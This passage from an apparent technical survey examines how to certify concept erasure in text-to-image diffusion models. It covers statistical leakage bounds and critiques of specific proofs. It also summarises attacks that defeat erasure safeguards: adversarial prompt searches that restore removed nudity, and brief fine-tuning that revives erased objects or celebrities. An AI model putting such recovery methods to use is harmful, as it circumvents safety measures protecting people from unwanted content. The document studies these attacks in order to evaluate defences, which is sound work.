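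An intermediate version would cover every noise array of ordinary length, say between 125 and 131, which includes more than 99.99% of random draws. The theorem does not settle whether a model can satisfy this version, because the proof does not show that the noise falls within that range. The intact church that Rusanovsky and colleagues tested is within the range, with a likelihood that corresponds to a length of about 126.

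## Bounding leakage statistically near the concept

Since nobody can check every input, a developer can restrict the claim to inputs that resemble the concept and accept a small chance of being wrong. Mansi and colleagues do this with a statistical certificate. They test an erased model on many embeddings near the concept and calculate an upper limit on its leakage there. They wanted an alternative to attack success rates, which rise the longer an attacker searches.

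### The neighbourhood

Let $u_c$ be the embedding of a reference prompt that names the concept, and let the columns of a matrix $V$ be directions in which the concept becomes more or less pronounced. The neighbourhood is

$$S_r(c)=\{u_c+V\alpha:\ \lVert\alpha\rVert\le r\}.$$

With a single direction, the neighbourhood is a line segment through $u_c$. The developer also chooses a distribution $Q$ over it, so the leakage $L$ is now an average over embeddings instead of prompts.

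The exact problem is to find a number $B$ that is certain to be at least $L$. The answer $B=1$ always works, so the difficulty lies in finding a smaller one. That would mean checking a continuous set of embeddings, each with every possible noise array, using an ideal detector. The approximate problem allows an error margin $\varepsilon$ and asks for an estimate $\hat B$, computed from random samples, with

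$$\Pr(L\le\hat B+\varepsilon)\ge1-\delta .$$

The probability is over the randomness of the test. With $\delta=0.01$, the test would give a limit below the true leakage at most 1% of the time.

### Adding up the bound

The test has three steps:

1. Take a prompt about the concept and move its embedding along $V$, which Mansi and colleagues call steering.
2. Use a classifier on the embedding to check whether it still carries the concept. Let $a$ be the share that fails.
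3. Generate images from the embeddings that pass, and use a second classifier to look for the concept in them. Let $b$ be the share of these images that show it.

Nobody looks at images from the embeddings that failed, so the proof assumes that all of them show the concept:

$$L\le a\cdot1+(1-a)\,b\le a+b .$$

The measured values of $a$ and $b$ can be wrong because the sample is finite and because the classifiers make mistakes. The theorem therefore adds the error rate of each classifier, which also comes from a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin for each of the four measurements. It states that the average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the sample size:

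$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

By the union bound, the chance that at least one margin fails is no more than the sum of the four values of $\delta$.

The worked example concerns violence in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, before any erasure.

| | Measured | Margin $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered embeddings that lose the concept | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 138,156 |
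| Errors of the embedding classifier | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 138,156 |
| Images that show the concept | 0.158 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 12,270 |
| Errors of the image classifier | 0.137 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 12,270 |
| Total | 0.697 | 0.040 | 0.010 | |

The first sample size is $\ln(1000)/(2\times0.005^2)$ and the second is $\ln(250)/(2\times0.015^2)$. Checking an embedding costs far less than generating an image, so the text measurements can have the tighter margin. The two classifier errors and the four margins add up to 0.311, and the bound is

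$$0.268+0.158+0.311=0.737 .$$

With 99% confidence, the leakage is at most 73.7%. Mansi and colleagues call this bound loose and say it is what one would expect from a model with nothing erased.

But only 0.158 of the total comes from images in which the classifier detected violence. If an erasure method reduced that figure to zero and left the other measurements unchanged, the certificate would still be 57.9%. Most of the rest comes from the text measurements, which are unnecessary if $Q$ covers only embeddings that the first classifier accepts. The bound then uses only the two image rows and their margins, and falls to 32.5%.

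### Bounds and attacks compared

The main experiments cover ten artistic styles, three kinds of harmful content (hate, sexual content and violence) and ten celebrities. Of the six erasure methods, the two not yet described are SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the concept, and CoGFD, which separates the features of concepts that appear together. For comparison, the researchers ran three attacks with up to 500 prompts per concept. Ring-A-Bell works without access to the erased model, MMA-Diffusion optimises prompts against that model's text encoder, and P4D uses the whole model's gradients. They ran P4D only on SD-Turbo, a smaller model of the same fast type.

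The table gives the certified bound in percent, averaged over concepts, with the highest attack success rate in brackets. Bold marks cases where an attack exceeded the bound.

| Method | SD-Turbo, styles | SD-Turbo, harmful | SD-Turbo, celebrities | SDXL-Turbo, styles | SDXL-Turbo, harmful | SDXL-Turbo, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 39.5 (38.4) | 28.9 (27.9) | 10.5 (6.9) | 29.9 (23.1) | 16.8 (15.7) | 31.9 (16.7) |
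| ESD | 63.7 (60.0) | 20.8 (19.4) | 55.2 (40.0) | 28.2 (11.4) | 54.6 (20.1) | 54.2 (10.8) |
| MACE | **42.7 (50.2)** | **21.9 (25.0)** | 53.6 (15.0) | 50.1 (10.8) | **32.5 (36.9)** | 21.3 (11.2) |
| SSD | 54.6 (38.3) | 71.1 (46.7) | 65.2 (13.3) | 46.6 (43.9) | 69.9 (42.7) | 54.2 (25.2) |
| UCE | 5.1 (2.5) | 49.2 (48.3) | 5.3 (3.4) | 25.9 (20.4) | 30.9 (30.8) | 50.8 (31.2) |
| CoGFD | 8.2 (5.4) | 19.5 (18.9) | 9.5 (8.6) | **15.1 (15.3)** | 48.0 (46.6) | 31.7 (25.5) |

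The bound exceeded every measured attack rate in 32 of the 36 cases. Mansi and colleagues attribute the other four to the kind of prompt that succeeded. Many were strings of word fragments with no clear connection to the concept, and these probably lie outside the neighbourhood. They consider such prompts unrealistic and suggest using them to find better steering directions, but an attacker has no reason to care whether a prompt makes sense. The neighbourhood is also very thin, because SDXL-Turbo represents a prompt by $77\times2{,}048=157{,}696$ numbers and the experiments vary it along only one direction.

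The theorem does not cover the attack prompts, so the four exceptions do not refute it and the other 32 cases do not confirm it. An attack rate is the share of successes among prompts that someone optimised, while the certificate bounds an average over $Q$, and either could be higher. A bound of 100% would have exceeded the attack rate in all 36 cases. In 15 of the 32, the bound exceeded the attack rate by less than the four percentage points that the sampling margins contribute.

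The largest gap is for SSD and celebrities on SD-Turbo, where the bound is 65.2% and the best attack reached 13.3%. Mansi and colleagues treat such gaps as leakage that the attacks missed, but a high total could also come from poor classifiers or from steering that often loses the concept. They report only the total for each method, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Some of the lowest bounds are hard to reconcile with the theorem. The margins account for 4 of the 5.1 points in UCE's bound for styles, which leaves 1.1 for two measured rates and two classifier error rates. The classifiers would have to be almost perfect on these ten styles, but their reported accuracies on SD-Turbo, 94.2% and 93.1%, imply errors of 5.8 and 6.9 points. CA's bound for harmful content on SDXL-Turbo has a similar problem. If violence alone contributes at least 57.9%, as in the worked example, the average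 over three categories must be at least 19.3%, but the table reports 16.8%. Either the measurements differed greatly from those in the example, or the reported bounds omit something.

### An average, despite the worst-case language

Mansi and colleagues describe their method as worst-case analysis and say the bound holds uniformly over the neighbourhood. By their own definition, however, $L$ is an average over $Q$, which can hide some very leaky embeddings. If $\ell(u)$ is the leakage at embedding $u$ and $B$ is a valid bound on the average, Markov's inequality limits their share:

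$$\Pr_{u\sim Q}\big(\ell(u)\ge t\big)\le\frac{B}{t}.$$

With $B=5.1\%$, up to 10.2% of the embeddings could produce the concept at least half the time. The steering does not search for these embeddings, because the researchers choose the steering distance from the embedding classifier's output without checking what the erased model generates.

An average is a reasonable target when the variation is accidental. In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) certified how often random typing errors leave a text-to-image model's output distribution unchanged. They argue that some risk is acceptable in every application, so it is more useful to know the share of harmful variations than whether any exist. An average is less suitable for attacks, because attackers choose their prompts to defeat the model.

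There is also a statistic between the average and the true maximum. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers the riskiest of the next $n$ queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose individual risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of the $n$ exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

Suppose one prompt in a thousand produces the concept more than half the time. A service that receives a thousand independent prompts then has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such prompt. The same calculation would work for an image generator if someone first estimated the leakage of many separate prompts.

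### Hundreds of prompts, 138,156 samples

The main experiments start from 600 test prompts per concept, and the worked example starts from 714. The researchers steer each of the 600 prompts by about 230 random distances to reach 138,156 samples. They argue that this is valid because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials but not distinct prompts.

That is correct for a guarantee about those particular prompts. It does not extend to other prompts about the concept, because results from the same prompt tend to be alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. With $n$ prompts and $K$ samples from each, the variance of the estimated average is

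$$\frac1n\Big(v_{\text{between}}+\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{K}\Big),$$

where $v_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between prompts' true rates and $v_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among samples from one prompt. More samples per prompt reduce only the second term. In a reading test for language models with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related answers for this reason.

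One can get a guarantee for new prompts by treating each prompt's average result as a single observation. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but with $n=714$ the four margins in the worked example grow from a total of 0.04 to about 0.26, and the bound rises from 73.7% to 96%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. The calculation also assumes that the 714 prompts are independent draws from the prompts of interest. For styles and celebrities, the prompts are a language model's paraphrases of a few templates, and these paraphrases may not resemble what people type.

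*BEAVER* (2025), a method for certifying language models, avoids the problem by drawing 300 whole prompts independently. For each one, it calculates guaranteed limits on the probability of a bad answer, then counts the prompts that are certainly risky. Only the choice of prompts is random, so the usual statistics for counts apply. In a privacy test, a prompt counted as risky if the model revealed a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. For each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the test were risky, with 95% confidence.

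### Classifiers in place of the ideal detector

The theorem allows for classifier errors, but only if the measured error rates also hold for the samples in the test. The steering makes this doubtful because the researchers draw distances near the point where the embedding classifier's output changes, which is where it is least reliable. Unlike an ordinary prompt about Monet, an embedding halfway between "Monet" and a neutral one has no obvious true label, so it is unclear what would count as an error. The choice of distances also affects the share of embeddings that fail, which is used directly to calculate the bound.

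Adding the image classifier's overall error rate gives a valid but loose bound, because it allows for every error being a missed picture of the concept. If the classifier misses at most a share $m$ of the pictures that show the concept, the leakage is at most the true detection rate divided by $1-m$. In the worked example, the detection rate with its margin is 17.3%. A miss rate of 15% would raise the bound to 20.4%, while adding the error rate and its margin gives 32.5%. Using the smaller figure would require evidence that the miss rate also holds for the erased model's pictures, where traces of the concept may be faint or distorted.

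### What 3,000 images can show

A simpler certificate needs no steering or embedding classifier. Fix a distribution of inputs, generate $n$ independent images and look for the concept. If the leakage is $L$, the chance of finding nothing is $(1-L)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest leakage that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$L=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

For $n=3{,}000$, the limit is 0.1%. The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also covers tests that find the concept a few times. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter version that reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction and gives 0.12%. Hoeffding's inequality is much looser for rare events. It gives 2.2% after 3,000 clean images and needs about 1.5 million to reach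 0.1%.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) had already used the same interval for unlearned language models. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, they put an upper bound on the probability that the next answer to a given prompt leaks the removed information. They found that seemingly forgotten information often appeared when they sampled many answers instead of taking only the most likely one.

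In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) sampled 1,500 images directly from each image model after nudity erasure. The NudeNet detector flagged 16.4% of UCE's images, 9.8% of ESD's and 1.4% of RECE's, a stronger relative of UCE. The 95% interval for RECE starts at 0.9%, which rules out complete erasure if the detector is right. After a further repair to the UCE model, Zhu found no flagged images in 1,500, which puts the upper end of the 95% interval at 0.25%.

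These figures still depend heavily on $Q$ and the detector. The 1,500 images came from only four explicit prompts. Safe latent diffusion leaked in 85.5% of images for those prompts but 14.1% for I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images without explicitly requesting them. When Zhu checked some of the models with a classifier based on CLIP, it flagged 29% to 99% of images, while NudeNet flagged 0.8% to 18%. Both detectors ranked the models in the same order, so the ranking is much better supported than any individual rate.

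### Events too rare to sample

Certifying a rate of one in a billion by direct sampling would take three billion clean images. Importance sampling can take far fewer. The researcher pushes the generation process towards the concept, then gives each image a weight that corrects for the push. If the push raises the chance of a horse from one in a billion to one in two, each horse counts for about two billionths, and the average over all images is again one in a billion.

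Zhu tested this method on a small diffusion model with a known answer. The method estimated a probability of $2.9\times10^{-9}$ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. For Stable Diffusion, Zhu relies only on rankings of how strong a push each model needs, because the absolute values shrink when the search for the best push runs longer. The probability estimate is an average of random weights, so it needs a separate error analysis before it can serve as an upper bound.

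Language models also allow a guaranteed lower bound on leakage. They assign a probability to every possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of the words in a harmful answer gives the exact probability of that answer. Nazeri and colleagues search for such answers and add up their probabilities to get the bound, which can be extremely small. A diffusion model starts from continuous noise and has no comparable list of outputs to add up, so a guaranteed lower bound on rare leakage from image generators would need a different method.

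### A bound that runs backwards

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, propose a certificate without a neighbourhood. They train a discriminator to tell from an image whether the prompt contained the concept, and train the image model to defeat it. If $e$ is the error rate of the best possible discriminator, they claim that the mutual information between concept and image is at most

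$$\log\frac1{1-2e}.$$

The formula gives the wrong answer at both extremes of the discriminator's performance. The limit is infinite when the discriminator can only guess ($e=0.5$), although the image then reveals nothing, and zero when the discriminator is always right ($e=0$). The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the information, but the argument needs an upper bound.

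In a correct version of the bound, if half the prompts contain the concept, the information is at most $1-2e$ bits, where $e$ is the error rate of the best possible discriminator. An error rate of 45% therefore limits the information to 0.1 bits. A weak discriminator's error rate can't be used here, because it may be high even when the images reveal the concept. Fu and colleagues also claim that independence on ordinary prompts extends to adversarial ones. Their proof assumes that adversarial prompts produce images from the same distribution as training prompts, but an attacker looks for prompts that violate this assumption.

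## Resisting recovery within a stated effort

Anyone who can download an erased model's weights can make it produce the concept again with enough effort, by training it on pictures of the concept if nothing else works. A claim that such a model resists recovery can therefore be true only if it states how much effort the model resists, for example: "A user who trains the model for an hour on one graphics card, with at most 50 pictures of churches, will not get churches in more than 5% of images."

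No paper on text-to-image models seems to state such a definition in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. The closest statement is in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, which requires

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} A_\pi\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\Pi$ is a set of attacks and $A_\pi$ is how often attack $\pi$ brings the concept back. The formula puts no limit on the attacker's effort, and the experiments cover five attacks, so a model that passes has withstood those five. The paper also requires a successful attack to produce an image that matches the prompt, because an attack can otherwise score well by fooling the detector.

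### What counts as effort

Let $K$ be the user's access to the model, such as prompts only or the full weights. Let the budget $b$ list the queries, computation, example images and training steps that the user may spend. Let $\mathcal A(K,b)$ contain every procedure that a user could carry out with this access and budget, and let $R(a,M)$ be the rate at which procedure $a$ gets the concept from model $M$ on a stated set of test prompts. The absolute version of the definition is

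$$R(a,M)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a\in\mathcal A(K,b).$$

A rule about outside help is also necessary. Otherwise, a user could ignore the erased model and generate the horse with a different model, or submit one of the example pictures. The images have to come from $M$, perhaps after further training, and the budget has to specify which other models the user may use.

Resistance to deliberate recovery matters mainly when the developer erases the concept before releasing any weights. Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download with nothing erased, so a person who wants a picture of a church has no reason to repair an erased copy. Accidental recovery matters even when the original model is public.

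### Cheaper than teaching it from nothing

The relative version asks whether recovery costs as much as teaching the concept to a model that never had it. Fix the access and all resources except one, say example pictures, and let $C(M)$ be the smallest amount of that resource with which someone can exceed the rate $\varepsilon$. The absolute version requires $C(M)>b$. The relative version requires

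$$C(M)\ge\rho\,C(M_r),$$

where $M_r$ is the retrained model and $\rho$ is 1, or slightly less to allow some tolerance.

Suppose a retrained model needs 200 pictures to learn churches. One erased model needs only 50, and another, whose developer deliberately made it hard to train, needs 400.

| Model | Pictures needed | Absolute, $b=40$ | Absolute, $b=100$ | Absolute, $b=300$ | Relative, $\rho=1$ |
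|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First erased model | 50 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Retrained model | 200 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Second erased model | 400 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The absolute version suits a developer who wants to prevent people from obtaining some kind of content. The relative version more directly tests whether any of the concept remains in the weights. But passing it doesn't prove the concept is gone, because a model can retain a concept and still be hard to train, as the second erased model shows.

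One successful recovery within the stated effort refutes an absolute claim, but a relative claim is hard even to refute, because the most efficient known way to teach churches to the retrained model gives only an upper limit on $C(M_r)$. If that way needs 200 pictures, someone may later find one that needs 50.

### From 100 queries to 10,000

Mansi and colleagues showed how much a measured success rate depends on the budget. They took three versions of SD-Turbo, with sexual content removed by ESD, UCE and the training-free method TraSCE respectively, and searched for prompts that would bring it back. They used three search methods and five random seeds at each budget.

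| Erasure method | Success with 100 queries | Success with 10,000 queries | Highest run at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

With a budget of 100 queries, this test would have revealed no failures in any of the three models. With 10,000 queries and a limit of 10%, only ESD would pass, and only on average. Success rose with each increase in the budget and did not level off, and results varied more between seeds. The researchers tried only three budgets (100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries), so success may level off soon after 10,000 or continue to rise.

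A longer search is more likely to succeed even if it doesn't use the results of earlier queries. If each query has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after 100 queries and 63% after 10,000. Real searches do use earlier results, so their chance of success can rise faster.

Mansi and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer their neighbourhood certificate, but it is an equally good reason to report the budget with every success rate.

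### Training that nobody meant as an attack

A user with the weights can also train the model further. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) reported in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can bring an erased concept back by accident. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with objects, erasing automobiles, ships and birds and then training on other objects. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased celebrities or objects, for five of the seven erasure methods.

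| Method | Celebrities, before further training | Celebrities, after | Objects, before further training | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 19% | 99% |
| EDiff | 0% | 69% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% | 40% | 99.9% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 3% |

This is strong evidence that the first three methods do not satisfy the relative version, even though nobody measured $C(M_r)$. A model trained without images of an actor's face cannot learn it from pictures of other people, so the retrained model would need effectively infinite effort with this training data, and anything recovered must already have been in the erased model.

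Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model. In that model, some recovery always occurs if later training changes the weights even slightly along the directions that the erasure altered. UCE may have been stable under unrelated training because this overlap was small, even if the celebrities were still represented in the weights.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, measured how soon an erased concept returns. After erasing "golf ball", they trained the model on ten other concepts in turn, with 50 pictures of each, starting with close relatives such as golf clubs and ending with piano keyboards. They used a classifier to screen the training pictures for golf balls. The "revival point" is the number of concepts after which the classifier finds golf balls in at least 30% of test images and the CLIP score, which measures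 how well images match the prompt, is within 0.02 of the original model's.

ESD reached this point after four concepts, or 200 pictures, and SalUn after three. MACE, UCE and Receler never reached it, and after all 500 pictures, golf balls appeared in 15%, 11% and 4% of their images, respectively. These results are more mixed than the claim in the paper's abstract that erased concepts "will revive" after further training.

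The revival point can also make a model look safer than it is. When models with nudity erased went through the same kind of training, the classifier found nudity in 61% of Receler's images, up from none, and in 70% of MACE's, up from 16%. *The Illusion of Unlearning* still lists both as resistant because their CLIP scores stayed below the threshold.

### The same test in another laboratory

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated this test with the same base model and thresholds. Golf balls came back in their ESD model after training on 50 pictures instead of 200. Their UCE model drew golf balls in 80% of images before any further training, compared with 1% for George and colleagues, and they suspect that UCE is sensitive to its settings. The fourfold difference in the ESD results, from nominally the same experiment,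 suggests that a single measurement of how many pictures it takes to restore a concept should not be treated as a fixed property of an erasure method.

Aladawi and colleagues then added about six minutes of extra training designed to make the erasure last. Golf balls now returned after training on 200 pictures instead of 50. Van Gogh's style, which had returned at the sixth of ten stages, no longer crossed the 30% threshold, though the classifier still found it in up to 28.6% of images. For a second variant of ESD, the extra training did not delay the return of golf balls. Aladawi and colleagues say their method ensures that later training cannot undo the erasure, but their golf ball results contradict this. The results do show that a developer can raise the effort that recovery takes, at least for training on unrelated pictures.

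### Seven minutes on one graphics card

Deliberate recovery is quicker. Liu and Zhang (*Erased or Dormant?*, 2025) erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and then trained each model to generate the missing object again. They tried two kinds of training, one of about 200 steps and the other of about 500. The figures are the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the object, which was 74.9% for the original model.

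| Erasure method | After erasure | After about 200 steps of one kind | After 500 steps of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Every recovery of the cassette player, the only object timed, finished in under seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The cassette player was an odd choice because the classifier recognised it in only 6.75% of the original model's images. But recovering the other objects took similar numbers of steps, so those recoveries probably took about as long.

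These results refute any absolute claim for ESD or UCE that assumes the user has the weights and can run ten minutes of such training. UCE was stable under unrelated training, but this gave little protection against someone trying to recover the object. Liu and Zhang also conclude that the concepts were dormant in the weights, but their experiment cannot show this because it did not include a model that had never learned the object. Such a model would also have learned something from the example pictures used in the 500-step training.

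### Two models with the same outputs

It seems natural to expect that an erased model with exactly the same outputs as the retrained one would be equally hard to teach. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with small language models:

1. They trained one model on English and Korean text, and a second on English alone. The second, called the oracle, stands for a model that never learned the unwanted skill.
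2. They trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages, until the difference was close to zero.
3. They trained a new model, with random initial weights, to copy the oracle in the same way.
4. They taught Korean to all three for 500 steps at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest relearning for each.

The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the new copy took about as long as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

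The outputs matched only approximately, and only on the kinds of text that Lee and colleagues used. But even models with identical outputs can relearn a skill at different speeds, as an example with two weights shows. Let the model's output be $f(x)=u\,v\,x$, and let the skill to relearn be $f(x)=x$. A model with $u=0$ and $v=1$ and a model with $u=0$ and $v=0.01$ both output zero for every input. Suppose both are trained by gradient descent on $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ with a step size of 0.5. The first step adds $0.5\,v$ to $u$. This raises $uv$ from 0 to 0.5 in the first model, which is halfway to the skill, but only to 0.00005 in the second, which needs thirteen steps to pass the halfway mark. The first model relearns faster because it had kept a useful weight, $v=1$.

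A model can therefore match a retrained model's outputs without meeting the relative version of the definition. A FADE score of zero would not show how quickly a user could bring the concept back. Lee and colleagues' models process text and have only 100 million weights, so their experiments do not show how large the gap would be for an image generator. But the two-weight example applies to any kind of network, and most erasure methods start from the original weights, as the bilingual model did.

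Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a new one from fresh weights to copy it. The copy was much harder to reteach. A variant that needs less computation adds noise to the unlearned model's weights before the copying stage. More noise makes the model harder to reteach, but the damage takes more computation to repair. At its most resistant, the variant was as hard to reteach as a model retrained on filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation.

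### A budget that even the retrained model fails

Ren and colleagues' text-to-image model, trained almost entirely on photographs, shows the opposite problem. It is about as close as anyone has come to a model retrained without the concept "art", yet about 22 paintings were enough, on average, to teach it a painter's style. An absolute definition that gives the user the weights and 50 example paintings would therefore fail a model trained on hardly any art. The photographs may partly explain this. When Ren and colleagues traced which training images had contributed most to a picture in the style of Matisse, the top matches were photographs, not the example paintings.

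A developer who erases a style can therefore either set the effort budget below what it takes to teach the style to a model that never had it, or try to make the erased model harder to teach than that one. The second option conflicts with a common reason for releasing weights, which is to let people train the model on their own subjects. Liu and Zhang call this a potential paradox, because people can teach a model an erased concept with the same tools they use to teach it what their dog looks like from a few pictures.

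The art-free model also shows why the relative version has to cover every route to the concept. After training on the same few paintings, it and Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated styles about equally well. That test alone would suggest that Stable Diffusion had never learned any art, but its easiest route to a famous painter's style is a single prompt that names the painter.

StyleAligned copies the style of a reference picture without further training. When it was applied to both models, an automatic measure of style similarity gave 0.47 for Stable Diffusion and 0.22 for the art-free model. Earlier exposure to art therefore made a large difference when the user only supplied a reference, although it made little difference when the user trained the model.

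### Will the budget outlast the next attack?

One objection is that any budget is arbitrary. There is no principled reason to choose 10,000 queries over 20,000, and a new recovery method can make last year's figure meaningless. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that raised the average share of images with explicit nudity from about 8% to 50% for erased versions of FLUX, and from 9% to 40% for erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both results were well above those of the earlier methods tested. The method assumes access to the original model, which can already generate nudity, so in this case it is more a test of erasure than a new threat. Still, it shows that earlier tests had underestimated how much was recoverable.

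Attempts to measure effort in a principled way have not removed the problem. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the remaining error over the course of relearning:

$$\text{delay}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(e_t-e^*\big),$$

where $e_t$ is the error on the forgotten data after $t$ steps and $e^*$ is the lowest error that training can reach. A larger sum means slower relearning. For convex models under plain gradient descent, they prove an upper limit on the delay and design an unlearning method to raise that limit. But an upper limit only says that relearning takes no longer than a certain amount, whereas a defender needs to know that it takes at least that long.

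On Stable Diffusion they had to use a different optimiser, Adam, and their additions slightly reduced the delay, from 538 to 517 for ESD and from 530 to 507 for SalUn. The abstract reports resistance to relearning for generative models too, but these figures are evidence against this.

The ranking of methods can also depend on what data the attacker has. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models, compares attackers who train the model on retained data, on forgotten data, or on both. A model can look robust to an attacker who uses only retained data and still return most of the forgotten content to one who uses both.

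Security engineers face the same objection and state limits anyway. A manufacturer may rate a safe for fifteen minutes against a listed set of tools. Better tools will make the rating obsolete, but a buyer can still compare it with the length of a night guard's round. On this view, the budget should be based on the expected attacker. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) follows this approach for language models, with limits specific enough that a reader who thinks they are too low can say which one and why. Its attacker has the unlearned weights but not the original ones, roughly the computing power of an ordinary user, at most 400 forgotten examples and at most 150 training steps.

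A researcher can also make a weaker claim. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every unlearned model the same 50 documents and at most 500 training steps, and claims only to rank the models at that budget. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports recovery at several points between 0 and 64 steps, as a share of what unlearning had removed:

$$\frac{p_t-p_0}{p_{\text{orig}}-p_0}.$$

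Here $p_t$ is the probability of the forgotten answer after $t$ steps, $p_0$ is its value just after unlearning, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is its value before unlearning. A curve like this lets readers apply their own limit on the number of steps. The paper also reports an average, which is less useful for this because it gives the first step as much weight as the last 32.

The reply from security practice answers the objection that an effort budget is arbitrary better than the objection that it goes out of date. A website operator can respond to a new attack by limiting queries or replacing the model. A developer who has released the weights cannot recall them, so the budget has to allow for recovery methods that do not exist yet, and no experiment can determine how large that allowance should be.

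## Removing a concept while preserving its neighbours

A model that returns a grey square for every prompt meets even the worst-case criterion with $\varepsilon=0$, so a definition of removal needs a preservation clause. Some real models come close to this. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that when its researchers switched off the part of the training loss that protects other concepts, attacks stopped working altogether because the model could no longer draw coherent pictures. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion*, tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which EDiff had removed nudity. It produced no nudity for 200 risky prompts, but its success rate on simple requests for a single object had fallen from 93% to 6%.

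### Pictures, activations or scores

The preservation clause can require that, for every prompt $y$ in a list of prompts to keep, the image distributions $p(x\mid y)$ and $p_0(x\mid y)$ differ by no more than some tolerance. It can instead limit changes in activations, the numbers that pass between layers of the denoising network. Wang and colleagues define preservation this way, and *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) trains for it by penalising changes in the outputs of cross-attention layers, where the prompt's embedding enters the network. Most experiments measure preservation with scores, such as how often a classifier still recognises a donkey when the prompt asks for one.

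The three versions can give different results. A model that produces the same excellent picture for every "donkey" prompt gets a perfect score, although its distribution of pictures has collapsed. Activations can also change while the pictures stay the same. For example, if a developer swaps two channels in a layer, along with the weights that take them as input, an activation of (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), a distance of 4.2. Of the three, the comparison of pictures is closest to what a user cares about but the hardest to measure.

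Comparing activations allows exact guarantees at a single layer. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) builds on a method that records the vector a concept produces in cross-attention and subtracts that direction from later prompts. Suppose the first coordinate stands for features that all cartoon characters share and the second for features of Snoopy alone, so that Snoopy is (3, 1) and Mickey Mouse is (2, 0). Removing the whole Snoopy direction turns Mickey into (0.2, −0.6). The paper instead removes only the part of Snoopy's vector that lies outside the directions to keep, which here is (0, 1). This leaves Mickey unchanged and turns Snoopy into (3, 0), a generic cartoon.

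Upman and colleagues prove that this projection leaves the kept directions unchanged, though their experiments use a softer version. The softer version removed Snoopy slightly better than the older method did and changed pictures of Mickey less. When they erased both characters together, Mickey was harder to remove than before. If a concept's vector lay entirely within the directions to keep, the projection would subtract nothing.

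### Overlapping regions

Wang and colleagues' impossibility theorem is about overlap of this kind. Fix one cross-attention layer and one denoising step, and let $\Phi_0(y)$ be the original model's activation for prompt $y$, averaged over positions in the picture. The activation region $\mathcal R_c$ of a concept $c$ contains the activations of all prompts for which the original model's picture shows $c$. Let $\mathcal R_c^{r}$ be the same region widened by a distance $r$ on all sides. The overlap coefficient is the share of the concept's widened region that other concepts also occupy:

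$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal R_c^{r}\cap\bigcup_{c'\ne c}\mathcal R_{c'}^{r}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal R_c^{r}\big)} .$$

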